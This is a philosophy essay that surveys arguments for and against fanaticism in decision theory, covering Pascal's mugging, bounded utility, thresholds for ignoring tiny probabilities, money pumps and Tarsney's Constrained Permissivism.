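Suppose for simplicity that the large universe contains a million other civilisations and the small one contains none. Design 1 will leave either 1,000,001 surviving civilisations or none, while Design 2 will leave either 1,000,000 or one. The expected number is the same, but Design 2 guarantees that life continues somewhere. Tarsney finds it entirely reasonable to prefer Design 2, and even to pay slightly higher taxes for it. Anteriority rules out any preference between the two designs if they cost the same.

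A defender of Anteriority could reply that an empty universe is bad for nobody, so the preference for Design 2 must come from something other than concern for people. This is probably correct, but it doesn't count against the preference, because wanting life to continue somewhere is a coherent and not especially strange aim.

Tarsney also doubts that we can identify the same merely possible person in different versions of the future. If we can't, it makes no sense to ask whether a member of group 7 has equal chances under the two prospects, and Anteriority loses its justification.

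### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's arguments concern events we can't affect. They assume totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives that ever exist. The lives of ancient Egyptians therefore count toward the value of every outcome we could bring about, though we can't change them.

Lives that a choice can't affect can still change which option is better for someone who isn't neutral towards risk. Suppose this person maximises the expected square root of the total number of good lives, and can either add 25 good lives for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of adding 81. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option is worth 5 and the gamble 4.5. If ancient Egypt contained 1,000 good lives, the certain option is worth 32.02 and the gamble 32.25. The person therefore needs to know how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt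 before deciding what to do today.

To avoid this, Wilkinson proposes Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking. Some bounded functions, including $1 - e^{-d/k}$, satisfy it as long as the agent can only gain. With that function, the 10,000 days the agent already expected therefore made no difference to whether he should pay the mugger.

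But this function has a ceiling and no floor. Suppose that one day of misery cancels out one happy day, and that $k$ is 10,000 days. This agent refuses every promise from Bostrom's mugger, but would give up a happy day to avoid a $10^{-16}$ chance of about 276,000 days (roughly 757 years) of misery, and so would pay a mugger who made threats instead. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell, 2023) proves more generally that Background Independence and the ordinary sure-thing principle, with some further premises about value and comparability, imply fanaticism about gains, losses or both. An expected utility maximiser who wants to avoid both needs a utility function with both a floor and a ceiling, and its choices then depend once again on events in ancient Egypt.

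Wilkinson also defends Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two prospects by the same positive number never changes their ranking. The square-root function satisfies this principle but not Background Independence, and the exponential function does the reverse. Among continuous utility functions that always increase with value, only linear ones satisfy both principles, so an expected utility maximiser who accepts both must be risk neutral.

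Wilkinson's "Indology" case is aimed at people who keep Background Independence and avoid fanaticism by giving up expected utility theory. We know even less about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt. Let $B$ be the unknown total value of what happened there. We can choose Safe, which adds $v$ for certain, or Risky, which adds a much larger value $V$ with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ that doesn't depend on $B$. Suppose an anti-fanatic thinks Risky is no better than Safe, however large $V$ is.

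Now consider the chance that the total value reaches some level $t$. Safe makes the difference if $B$ falls short of $t$ by no more than $v$. Risky makes the difference if $B$ falls short by no more than $V$ and the gamble pays off. Risky therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level if, for all $t$,

$$P(t-v \le B < t) \;\le\; \varepsilon \, P(t-V \le B < t)$$

This condition can hold if our uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough. Many Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with very thick tails, satisfy it when $V$ is large. Stochastic dominance then requires the anti-fanatic to rank Risky above Safe.

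But suppose archaeologists could discover the exact value of $B$. Whatever the value, it would be a fixed amount added to both options, so by Background Independence Risky would again be no better than Safe. The anti-fanatic prefers Risky while knowing that discovering any value of $B$ would remove that preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, and concludes that Risky must have been better than Safe all along.

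The combination is uncomfortable, but it isn't always strange for a choice to depend on remote facts. A botanist who wants a rare orchid to survive should find out whether it also grows on another continent before risking the local plants in an experiment. The botanist can't affect the distant orchids, but their existence changes how much the local ones matter to the species' survival. Egypt and the Indus Valley seem irrelevant because, on a totalist view, good lives elsewhere never make another good life less valuable.

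### The arguments in infinite cases

A stronger principle than Background Independence is Separability, on which even uncertain events far away never affect how we should rank our options, provided we can't influence those events. It gives a short argument for fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* presents a version in which the distant events happen on Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light-years away. We can simplify it to ten equally likely states, with the numbers counting happy lives:

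| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | ... | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 |
| Risky | 11 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| Kepler-186f | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 9 |
| Safe plus Kepler-186f | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 10 |
| Risky plus Kepler-186f | 11 | 1 | 2 | ... | 9 |

The last two rows contain the same totals in a different order, except that Risky has an 11 where Safe has a 10. The total with Risky is therefore better by stochastic dominance. Separability implies that Risky is also better without the distant planet, so a one in ten chance of 11 lives is better than one life for certain. We can make the chance as small as we like by adding more states.

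Russell shows, however, that Separability contradicts stochastic dominance when prospects have infinitely many possible outcomes. Let lottery $W$ be the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. Lotteries $X$ and $Y$ also depend on one toss of a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, they pay as follows:

| Tosses until tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
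| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| $Y$ | 3 | 7 | 15 | ... |
| $X + Y$ | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

If the bonus coin lands tails, $X$ and $Y$ swap rows. Each therefore has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. $W$ has the same odds but creates one more life in each case, so it is better than both $X$ and $Y$. By Separability, running $W$ both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running $X$ here and $Y$ there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

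The Indology argument has a similar problem. It relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, which says that if one prospect isn't better than another whatever the answer to some question, it isn't better before we know the answer. Fanatics violate this principle too. In the earlier game with two coins, Pascal prefers the Blue ticket to the Green one, but he would prefer Green once he knew what Blue had won, whatever the prize. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together therefore imply that fanaticism is false, so an argument for fanaticism can't use both.

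Anteriority has a similar problem. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands tails, and there are groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, possible people. The $n$th group exists only if the game lasts at least $n$ tosses. Its members are happy if the game ends on toss $n$ and miserable if it goes on longer. However the game ends, there is one more happy person than there are miserable people. If we swap happiness and misery, there is always one more miserable person than there are happy people. Yet each possible person has the same chances in both versions, since anyone who exists is equally likely to be happy or miserable. So Anteriority requires indifference between a prospect that is sure to turn out well and one that is sure to turn out badly.

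A defender of fanaticism can restrict these principles to prospects with finitely many outcomes. Russell calls the restricted form of Separability "Simple Separability". It is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough for the argument with ten states. The Indology argument as it stands doesn't work under this restriction, because it relies on a background with infinitely many possible values. Russell replaces it with an argument that uses the sure-thing principle, which covers only finite divisions of the possibilities.

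Russell worries that the usual reasons for the restricted principles support the unrestricted ones equally well. If distant lives are irrelevant because we can't affect them, their irrelevance shouldn't depend on how many possibilities there are. But restrictions of this kind are common in mathematics. We can add finitely many numbers in any order, while reordering an infinite series can change its sum, and nobody rejects the rule for finite sums because of this. So the restricted principles may well be true, but Russell's doubt still somewhat weakens an argument based on them.

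Separability can even support the case against fanaticism. The contradiction depends on an assumption Russell calls Compensation, that a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Without it, we can give each galaxy its own bounded utility function and add the results. Distant events then never affect how we should rank our local options, even in infinite cases, and the total is bounded, so fanaticism is false. But a galaxy can then become so full of value that nothing more we do there could make up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the consistent views.

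### Which premises apply to arbitrary aims

Transitivity, Superdominance and stochastic dominance don't depend on what an agent cares about. An expected utility maximiser whose utilities are bounded above and below can satisfy all three, so they can't establish fanaticism on their own. The other premises mostly concern moral value. Positive Additions and Compensation are about how the value of one group of people compares with that of another, and totalism is a theory of what makes the world better. Someone who cares only about counting blades of grass can accept all these claims and still have no reason to want more happy people.

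In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks only about his own happy days. To apply the argument from individual chances to him, we could replace the groups of people with groups of days. Anteriority would then require him to be indifferent between two prospects whenever they give each possible day the same chance of being happy. This is much less plausible than the original principle, because days don't have interests of their own as people do. Pascal may reasonably want to be fairly sure of getting a decent number of happy days, and a principle of fairness between persons gives him no reason to give up that wish.

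Someone who wants to do what is morally best can't set the premises aside so easily. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a small doubt may be enough to make such a person a fanatic. Suppose the person is almost sure that moral value has a ceiling, but has some credence in a theory on which it doesn't. Suppose also that both theories rank prospects by expected utility, that the person does so too, and that the person's preferences follow the theories wherever they agree. If one theory ranks an option higher and the other ranks it equal, the person must prefer it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the two theories' functions:

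$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$$

Both weights are positive. If $u_2$ has no ceiling, neither does $u$, however small $\alpha_2$ is.

Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could treat this as an objection to handling moral doubt with expected utility theory. One alternative is to follow only the theory one finds most probable, which would let this person keep the ceiling. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who is sure what they want and isn't trying to do what is morally best. They can think it quite likely that moral value is unlimited and still refuse the mugger, because their utility function doesn't represent moral value.

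## Arguments that everyone should ignore tiny chances

A ceiling on utility blocks the mugger's argument by limiting how much Pascal can value happy days. Other proposals leave his values unchanged and change how he treats the probability. If being rational requires ignoring chances as small as one in 10 quadrillion, Pascal must keep his wallet even though his utility is linear and unbounded.

The idea of ignoring tiny chances is as old as the St. Petersburg game. Tarsney traces it back at least to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1714. Later writers proposed specific thresholds. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) reports that Buffon chose one in 10,000 and Condorcet one in 144,768, both after considering everyday risks that people neglect. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in two quadrillion.

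Each threshold gives the St. Petersburg game a modest value. Suppose the game pays in happy days, and an agent with linear utility ignores every prize they have less than the threshold chance of reaching. The game is then worth about 14 days on Buffon's threshold, 18 on Condorcet's and 51 on Monton's.

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes a weaker claim than Monton, namely that rationality doesn't require people to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Smith wanted to solve the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which gains alternate with losses. Its prizes contribute the following amounts to the expected payoff:

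$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \cdots$$

This series adds up to about 0.69 in the order shown, but we can make it add up to any number by rearranging its terms, and the game doesn't specify an order. If the agent leaves out the least probable prizes, only finitely many terms remain, and their sum is the same in every order.

Smith's claim permits Pascal to keep his wallet but doesn't forbid him to pay. Under Monton's threshold, Pascal's credence of $10^{-16}$ is too small to count, so he must refuse no matter how many days the mugger promises. The threshold is harder to apply to Balfour's mugger, who wants a pint. Pascal gives the mugger's story a $10^{-15}$ chance of being true, which is above the threshold, but gives the pint only a $10^{-17}$ chance of securing humanity's whole future, which is below it. He can't apply the rule until he knows which of these probabilities it covers.

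### Why small probabilities might not count

The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* uses the old argument that expected value is a good guide because repeated bets average out to look for a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. Someone who made one deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. If each had a $10^{-21}$ chance of paying off, the chance that none would pay off is 0.999999999998. The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if all the deals of that kind a person could make in a lifetime would pay off less than once on average.

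In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes a case in which maximising expected utility almost certainly turns out badly, even over a very long run. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for 50 years, and then Satan will repeat the offer. The chance of the coin landing heads even once in 20 million tosses is only one in a googolplex. Pascal keeps accepting because the expected utility is enormous, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. If we ought to follow whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, Pascal ought not to maximise expected utility in this case.

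This is a good reply to the argument from repeated bets, but it doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. Readers of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* pointed out that most people would have to stop wearing seat belts and buying fire insurance if they ignored everything they expect to happen less than once in their lives. One reader proposed an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. The promoter pays one dollar to every ticket holder except a randomly chosen "winner", who must pay the promoter $20,000. Someone who ignores a one in 10,000 chance thinks each ticket is a free dollar, and the promoter makes $10,001. A much lower threshold would avoid these results, but we could no longer justify it by what a person can expect to happen in one lifetime.

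### Improbable states and improbable outcomes

The simplest rule ignores every state of the world with a probability below the threshold and calculates expected value from the rest. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and two paths home are equally pleasant, but one carries a one in 20,000 risk of a fatal rockfall. The rule ignores the rockfall and rates the paths as equally good, even though the safe path is better if the rocks fall and just as good if they don't. Tarsney cites Yoaav Isaacs among the philosophers who object that such rules conflict with dominance.

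Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists related faults. The agent doesn't distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or the risk of a bad outcome from an equal risk of a much worse one. They also won't bet on a state they ignore, however generous the terms. We could fix the example of the two paths by letting the agent use the ignored states to break ties.

Breaking ties doesn't help decide what counts as one state. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket's win is a state with a probability of one in a million, so the rule ignores every state and leaves nothing to calculate with. Its defenders can instead ignore states that are, say, at least 1,000 times less probable than the most probable one. But we can divide any state further by adding irrelevant details. Suppose a flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and we divide the crash into a million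 states according to which number wins an unrelated lottery. Each state then has a probability of one in 100 million, so if we leave the safe arrival as a single state, a passenger following the rule ignores the crash altogether.

Ignoring improbable outcomes instead of improbable states prevents this particular trick, because two crashes that differ only in a lottery number are the same outcome for someone who doesn't care about the number. But people care about many small differences. A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagined that eating badly adds a one in a million chance of each of a million different diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately will ignore them all and eat badly, but grouping them together shows that the chance of catching at least one is about 63 per cent if the risks are independent.

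Under this rule, improving a prospect can also make it look worse. Suppose a patient ignores outcomes at least 1,000 times less probable than the most probable one. They have a 99 per cent chance of 10,000 more happy days and a 1 per cent chance of dying tonight, so they ignore neither outcome. Now suppose that if the patient survives, a fair draw will add a whole number of happy seconds, from 1 to 99,000, to their life. Survival now has 99,000 possible outcomes, each with a probability of one in 100,000. Death tonight is 1,000 times more probable than any of them. The patient must therefore ignore every outcome except death, although the draw can only lengthen their life.

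### Cutting off the tails

A better rule applies a probability threshold $\varepsilon$ to levels of value instead of individual states or outcomes. A level of value $v$ is in the right tail of a prospect if the chance of getting $v$ or more is less than $\varepsilon$, and in the left tail if the chance of getting $v$ or less is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent calculates expected value assuming the result will be in neither tail, and breaks ties by ordinary expected value.

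This rule handles the patient's case well. With a threshold of one in 1,000, it ignores only the shortest and longest lifetimes up to that probability, so it keeps the 1 per cent chance of death and nearly all of the possible lifetimes. With the tie-breaker, the rule also satisfies stochastic dominance.

Its main difficulty appears when an agent learns something between two choices. Barrett gives an example with two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10 per cent chance that both are "winners" and a 90 per cent chance that both are "losers". If they are winners, Risky is equally likely to contain a million dollars or nothing.

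| | Winners, Risky full (5%) | Winners, Risky empty (5%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Suppose the threshold is 6 per cent, which is absurdly high but keeps the numbers simple. The agent ignores the chances of both the million dollars and the empty box, so Risky is worth $20. Safe has a 10 per cent chance of containing $1,000, which is above the threshold, so it is worth $109. The agent prefers Safe.

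But once the agent learns which kind of boxes these are, they will prefer Risky in either case. If the boxes are losers, Risky's $20 is better than Safe's $10. If the boxes are winners, a 50 per cent chance of a million dollars is well above the threshold, so Risky is worth $500,000. The agent will therefore pay to get Safe at the start and pay again to swap it for Risky, although they could have taken Risky for nothing.

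An agent who looks ahead avoids that loss but can still suffer a similar one. Suppose they can either buy Safe now or wait, find out whether the boxes are winners, and then take either one for free. They know they would choose Risky if they waited, but they now prefer Safe, so they pay for a box they could have had for free.

These preferences violate independence, because whether a million dollars counts depends on the total probability of the prospect's other outcomes. Kosonen calls money pumps of this kind "a difficult challenge" for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

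### Small differences in probability

So far the rare prize has belonged to only one of the options. More often the prize is possible whatever we do, and our choice changes its probability slightly. Tarsney compares two choices, which we can illustrate with a prize worth a million happy days:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| *First choice: probabilities* | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
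| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| *Second choice: probabilities* | 49.9999% | 50.0001% |
| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In both choices, taking the long shot means giving up one certain day to raise the chance of the prize by two in a million, and the long shot's expected value is one day higher. In the second choice, though, both states have a probability of about a half, so there is no tiny probability to ignore. Anyone who finds it fanatical to give up the day in the first choice will probably think the same about the second.

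Voting is a choice of the second kind. One vote raises a candidate's chance of winning very slightly from, say, 50 per cent, rather than from zero. If the voter stays at home and watches television for an hour, they enjoy that hour whoever wins. A donor faces the same kind of choice between reducing the risk of human extinction and giving cash to very poor people. Humanity might survive or die out whichever the donor chooses, and a donation to reduce the risk changes the odds by a tiny amount.

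Cutting off the tails makes no difference in these cases. In another of Barrett's examples, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a $10^{-18}$ chance of producing $10^{27}$ happy lives. A donor who cuts off the tails ignores the research prize and saves the 1,000. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that $10^{27}$ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. That outcome is no longer in the tail, so the extra $10^{-18}$ chance counts in full. That extra chance is worth a billion lives in expectation, so the donor funds the research.

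It is more surprising that bounded utility doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent's utility for $d$ happy days is $1 - e^{-d/k}$, with $k$ equal to 10,000 days. The agent has a one in a million risk of dying tonight and will otherwise have 200,000 happy days. They can have either one extra happy day, which they will get even if they would otherwise have died tonight, or a one in a billion reduction in the risk. At 200,000 days they are so close to their ceiling that another day adds almost nothing. The day is valuable mainly in the unlikely case that they would otherwise have none, so its expected utility is

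$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-10}$$

The reduction in risk is worth about $10^{-9}$ in utility, because it raises the agent's chance of getting almost the maximum utility, rather than almost none, by one in a billion. The agent therefore gives up the day for it. An agent with linear utility would keep the day, because the same reduction is worth only 0.0002 days to them. The ceiling that protected the agent from the mugger has made them more willing than a linear agent to make sacrifices for a tiny change in probability.

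### A cycle of improvements

To cover these cases, an anti-fanatic needs a more general requirement. On Tarsney's version, there must be some improvement and some probability $p$ such that the agent always prefers making the improvement for certain to moving a probability of $p$ or less from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how good the better outcome is or how likely it already was.

Tarsney proves that this requirement leads to preferences that go round in a circle. Three equally likely states are enough to show how. Suppose the improvement is one extra happy year and $p$ is 1/3. The numbers are years of happy life:

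| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A again | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one year in two states and takes away two years in the third. The requirement makes the agent prefer every step. For the step from A to B, suppose the agent starts with 0, 3 and 3 years in the three states. A sure extra year turns this into 1, 4 and 4, which is B. Moving a probability of 1/3 from 0 years to 3 years instead turns it into 3, 3 and 3, which is A. The agent must prefer the sure year, so it prefers B to A.

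The other two steps work in the same way. Starting from 1, 1 and 4 years, a sure extra year gives C, while raising the second state from 1 to 4 gives B, so the agent prefers C to B. Starting from 2, 2 and 2, a sure extra year gives A, while raising the third state from 2 to 5 gives C, so the agent prefers A to C. The agent's preferences are now

$$A \succ C \succ B \succ A$$

Nobody would treat a probability of 1/3 as negligible, but a smaller threshold only makes the circle longer. With a threshold of $1/n$, we use $n$ equally likely states and start with $n$ years in each. Each step takes $n-1$ years from a different state and adds one year to every other state. After $n$ steps, every state is back at $n$ years. If the agent ignores only differences below one in a quadrillion, there need not be a circle with fewer than a quadrillion steps. At one trade per second, a circle of that length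 would take about 32 million years to complete.

The length makes the agent hard to exploit, but the preferences are still inconsistent. In Tarsney's version, the trades leave the agent worse off. If we start with 4 years in every state and let the rejected option raise one state by four years, the same reasoning leads from 4, 4 and 4 to 1, 5 and 5, then to 2, 2 and 6, and finally to 3, 3 and 3. The agent approves every step and loses a year for certain. Someone who has complete and transitive preferences and prefers four certain years to three must refuse at least one of these trades. They then prefer a small shift in probability to a sure improvement, which the general requirement forbids.

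A person could avoid this conclusion by assigning the same, maximum utility to every future that is good enough, say, at least as good as a trillion people living long and happy lives. Further improvements would then add no utility, so the steps would eventually stop being improvements. Tarsney finds this implausible because the person would be indifferent between two certain futures even if one was plainly better. The remaining option is to accept circular preferences, which Tarsney considers a very serious drawback even when the circles are long.

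### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls any theory that rejects fanaticism "moderate", and argues that none of the arguments for fanaticism gives us much reason to abandon moderation. Barrett is most attracted to a moderate theory called difference-making discounting. Under this theory, an agent works out what would happen regardless of their choice, subtracts this baseline from each option state by state, and cuts off the tails of the distribution of differences. The donor in the example above would save the 1,000 lives, because the research has only a $10^{-18}$ chance of making a difference.

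This theory has its own money pump, which Barrett credits to Pietro Cibinel. Suppose an agent ignores differences in probability of 5 percentage points or less and starts with a guaranteed million dollars. They will pay to swap it for a 95 per cent chance of a million plus a guaranteed $50, because they ignore the 5-point drop in probability. With that as their new baseline, they will pay again for a 90 per cent chance of a million plus a guaranteed $100. The original million is now 10 percentage points more likely than the one they have, which is too big a difference to ignore, so they pay a third time to get it back.

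In the devil's series of trades, a dying woman gives up a little probability each time for a far longer life. Barrett replies that the threshold for a negligible chance is vague. Removing one grain of sand doesn't stop a heap from being a heap, yet heaps and single grains are clearly different. In the same way, no slight loss of probability seems to make a chance negligible, although some chances clearly are negligible and others clearly aren't. Barrett also compares the threshold to the line between inattention and negligence, since there is no exact number of seconds for which a parent may look away from a child.

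This vagueness explains why every proposed threshold looks arbitrary and each of the devil's trades looks good on its own. It helps less with difference-making discounting, because each trade the woman accepts becomes the baseline for the next. She sees a large loss of probability only when she compares her last ticket with her first. Barrett concedes that vagueness doesn't prevent this money pump.

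Barrett answers the argument from distant lives by pointing to Russell's proof that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. Fanatics can restrict Separability to finite cases, but Barrett objects that the restricted principle would hardly ever apply, since we can't be certain that no distant alien has ever played a St. Petersburg game. Barrett would rather give up stochastic dominance and keep the idea behind Separability, which is that what we can't affect shouldn't change how we rank our options.

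Difference-making discounting has a serious drawback, which is that it can favour a stochastically dominated option. In the ten-state example with Kepler-186f, discounting with a threshold just above one in ten favours Safe, although Risky stochastically dominates it once we count the lives on the distant planet. Someone who chooses Safe must care about making a difference themselves, and not only about how many happy lives there are. Tarsney thinks we ought to care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make.

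Barrett argues that money pumps hurt fanatics at least as badly as people who ignore tiny chances, because someone who prefers a St. Petersburg ticket to any prize will pay any finite amount to swap a prize for a new ticket. But the fanatic's losses depend on a game with infinitely many possible prizes, while the trick with the two boxes needs only three states. A realistic threshold does make the trick less of a problem. With Monton's threshold, the chance that the boxes are winners would have to be below about one in a quadrillion, so Safe would have to contain more than 10 quadrillion dollars before the agent preferred it to a sure extra $10 or so in the losing case.

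Barrett also acknowledges that bounded utility avoids these inconsistencies, but sets it aside because its verdicts can be even stranger than the fanatic's. If a world of 10 billion happy lives is already close enough to the upper bound, an agent may prefer a $10^{-18}$ chance of adding one life to an otherwise almost empty world over a near-certainty of adding $10^{60}$ lives to the populous one. This is a strong objection to a low bound on moral value, but it is weaker against someone choosing for themselves, who may reasonably think that a long enough life leaves little more to want.

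Even if all of Barrett's replies succeed, they show only that Pascal needn't always prefer a long shot with a large enough prize. Monton draws the stronger conclusion that Pascal must ignore the mugger's offer. To support it, Monton has to explain why it is a mistake to consider a chance of one in 10 quadrillion and decide that the prize is worth giving up a wallet for. Thresholds for ignoring small chances don't explain this, because their defenders usually choose them by asking which chances they would already be willing to neglect.

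## What guidance a permissive theory can give

If reason neither requires nor forbids taking long odds, Pascal can pay the mugger or keep his wallet without making a mistake. He may find this unhelpful, since he wanted to know which to do. Critics have long complained that expected utility theory leaves people without this guidance, but they have two different problems in mind.

### Two complaints about weakness

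One complaint is that when two people with the same credences meet the same mugger, the theory lets one pay and the other refuse. The other complaint is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies utilities only after the agent has said which prospects they prefer. The philosopher Martin Peterson objects that someone who already knows how they rank every risky option has no use for a formula that returns the same ranking.

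Realists, who think utility measures something like strength of desire, can answer the second complaint. They can work out what Pascal should do before he has formed any preference about the mugger, and need only admit that someone with different desires should do the opposite. Constructivists face both complaints. They derive utilities from preferences between prospects, and Pascal's preference about the mugger's offer is one of those preferences.

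José Luis Bermúdez argues that decision theory can't restrict what people do in new situations if their choices reveal all their preferences. Buchak's (2009) review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes two repairs that he considers and rejects. The first is to count something as a preference only when a person's words and choices agree. But when they disagree, the person has to decide which to endorse, and needs a settled preference to do so. The second is to let utility measure how good outcomes really are. We could then criticise a new choice, but Bermúdez thinks the agent couldn't use the theory to make one, because people can only act on what they believe to be good.

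Bermúdez also holds that a theory can't assess people's choices unless it can guide them. Buchak is not convinced, because we also assess things that people don't deliberate about, such as how they set up the problem. Buchak's point seems right, but it doesn't help Pascal, who wants advice before he chooses.

### From old choices to new ones

Bermúdez's claim about new situations is too strong if an agent's existing preferences obey the axioms. Maya, whose utilities follow the square root of years of life, answered questions about three lengths of life, and her answers determined how she must value a coin toss that nobody had asked her about. If she finds that she values it differently, she can't use the theory to decide which preference to change, but finding the conflict is still useful, just as it is useful to find a contradiction in one's beliefs before knowing which belief to change.

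Her answers are much less informative about the mugger's offer. They cover lives of up to 100 years, and he is offering her $10^{18}$ days, or about 2.7 quadrillion years. Suppose she expects to live another 49 years and each extra year is worth no more to her than the one before. The 19 years from 81 to 100 add 0.1 to her utility, so each year after that adds at most about 0.005. At a credence of $10^{-16}$, the promise is worth at most 0.0014. The day she would give up is worth about 0.00002, so her answers are consistent with accepting the offer. But they are also consistent with a utility function that hardly rises after 100 years, in which case the promise is worth less than $10^{-16}$ and she should refuse.

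A general pattern of choices settles far more. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich or poor they were, and an extra dollar never matters more to them as they get richer. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if this person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

To see why, call the utility of the last $100 they own one unit. Because they reject the bet, another $110 is worth at most one unit to them. They would reject it again if they were $110 richer, which means that the next $110 is worth at most ten elevenths as much as the first, and so on. All possible gains together are therefore worth at most

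$$1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \cdots = 11$$

Losses become more serious in the same way. The first and second $100 cost at least one unit each, the third and fourth at least 1.1 each, the fifth and sixth at least 1.21 each. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

$$2\,(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4) \approx 12.2$$

The loss would lower the person's utility by more than even the best possible gain would raise it, so they refuse a bet with an even chance of each. They would also refuse to pay $100 for a one in 13 chance of unlimited wealth. The result changes little if they would accept the small bet once they were rich. Someone who has $290,000, and would reject the small bet at any wealth below $300,000, must still refuse to risk $1,000 on an even chance of winning $700,000.

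So consistency can guide people by extrapolation, but the guidance can be absurd. People who habitually turn down small bets have a good reason to stop once they see what the habit implies. The theory equally allows them to keep the habit and turn down the $700,000, but most people would easily choose to drop the habit.

The same reasoning can settle the mugger's case. Suppose Pascal would turn down an even chance of losing 100 happy days or gaining 110, however many days he had. Then no promise could be worth more than about 1,210 times the day he would give up, so with a credence of $10^{-16}$ in the promise, he would have to refuse. If he is instead risk-neutral, as he says in Bostrom's dialogue, he accepts the small bet and must pay the mugger to be consistent.

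### The complaint that the theory is too strict

Many people would turn down the small bet but gladly risk $1,000 on an even chance of a million. If they would make both choices at every level of wealth, they don't maximise expected utility, and expected utility theorists must call them irrational. Anyone who finds their attitude sensible has the opposite complaint, that the theory forbids too much.

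Buchak's theory of risk explains how such a person could be reasonable, because it lets people decide how much weight to give a chance of doing better against the risk of doing worse. Expected utility theory lets people want almost anything, but requires everyone to weigh these chances in the same way.

Ines, whose risk function is $r(p) = p^2$, can have both attitudes. Suppose her utilities are linear in dollars. She values the small bet at $-100 + 0.25 \times 210 = -47.5$ and turns it down. An even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $G$ dollars is worth

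$$-1{,}000 + 0.25 \times (G + 1{,}000)$$

to her, so she accepts if $G$ is more than 3,000. An expected utility maximiser can express caution only in how quickly utility levels off, and a function that levels off fast enough to reject the small bet everywhere has little left to offer for large gains.

Thoma raises a similar concern about instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends. If decision theory is a theory of instrumental rationality, it should criticise people only for choices that serve their ends badly. Ines wants more money and knows the odds. It is hard to say which of her ends she fails to serve by turning down the small bet, unless we assume that the best means are those with the highest expected utility.

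The two complaints are compatible, because one is about what people may want and the other is about how they may pursue it. But relaxing the rules about risk doesn't protect people from the mugger. If Ines also values happy days linearly, she treats a chance of $10^{-16}$ as if it were $10^{-32}$, so she pays once the mugger promises more than $10^{32}$ days.

### Constrained Permissivism

Tarsney proposes rules that apply directly to long odds and calls the resulting view Constrained Permissivism. It permits an agent to maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes. It also permits gaps in preference between sure things and long shots. It forbids fanatical preferences, mainly because of the money pump with two coins. It also forbids a general policy of preferring sure improvements to small enough shifts in probability, because that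 policy makes preferences circular.

Within these limits, an agent can still be very close to a fanatic. Their utility could increase linearly with the length of a blissful life until the number of years is too large to write without special notation, and level off only after that. Such an agent would pay Bostrom's mugger. The limits also allow an agent whose utility levels off almost at once and who would refuse every long shot of that kind.

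For any finite list of prospects, some permissible set of preferences ranks them exactly by expected value. But if an agent always preferred sure improvements to tiny shifts in probability, their preferences would form a cycle after finitely many steps, so there are finite lists on which no permissible set of preferences matches theirs.

The usual argument against gaps in preference is that they let people make foolish sequences of choices. Suppose Pascal has no preference between 1,000 happy days for certain and a long shot, and none between 999 days and the same long shot. He can take the 1,000 days now or move on to a second choice, between 999 days and the long shot. His preferences allow him to move on and then take the 999 days, giving up a happy day for nothing.

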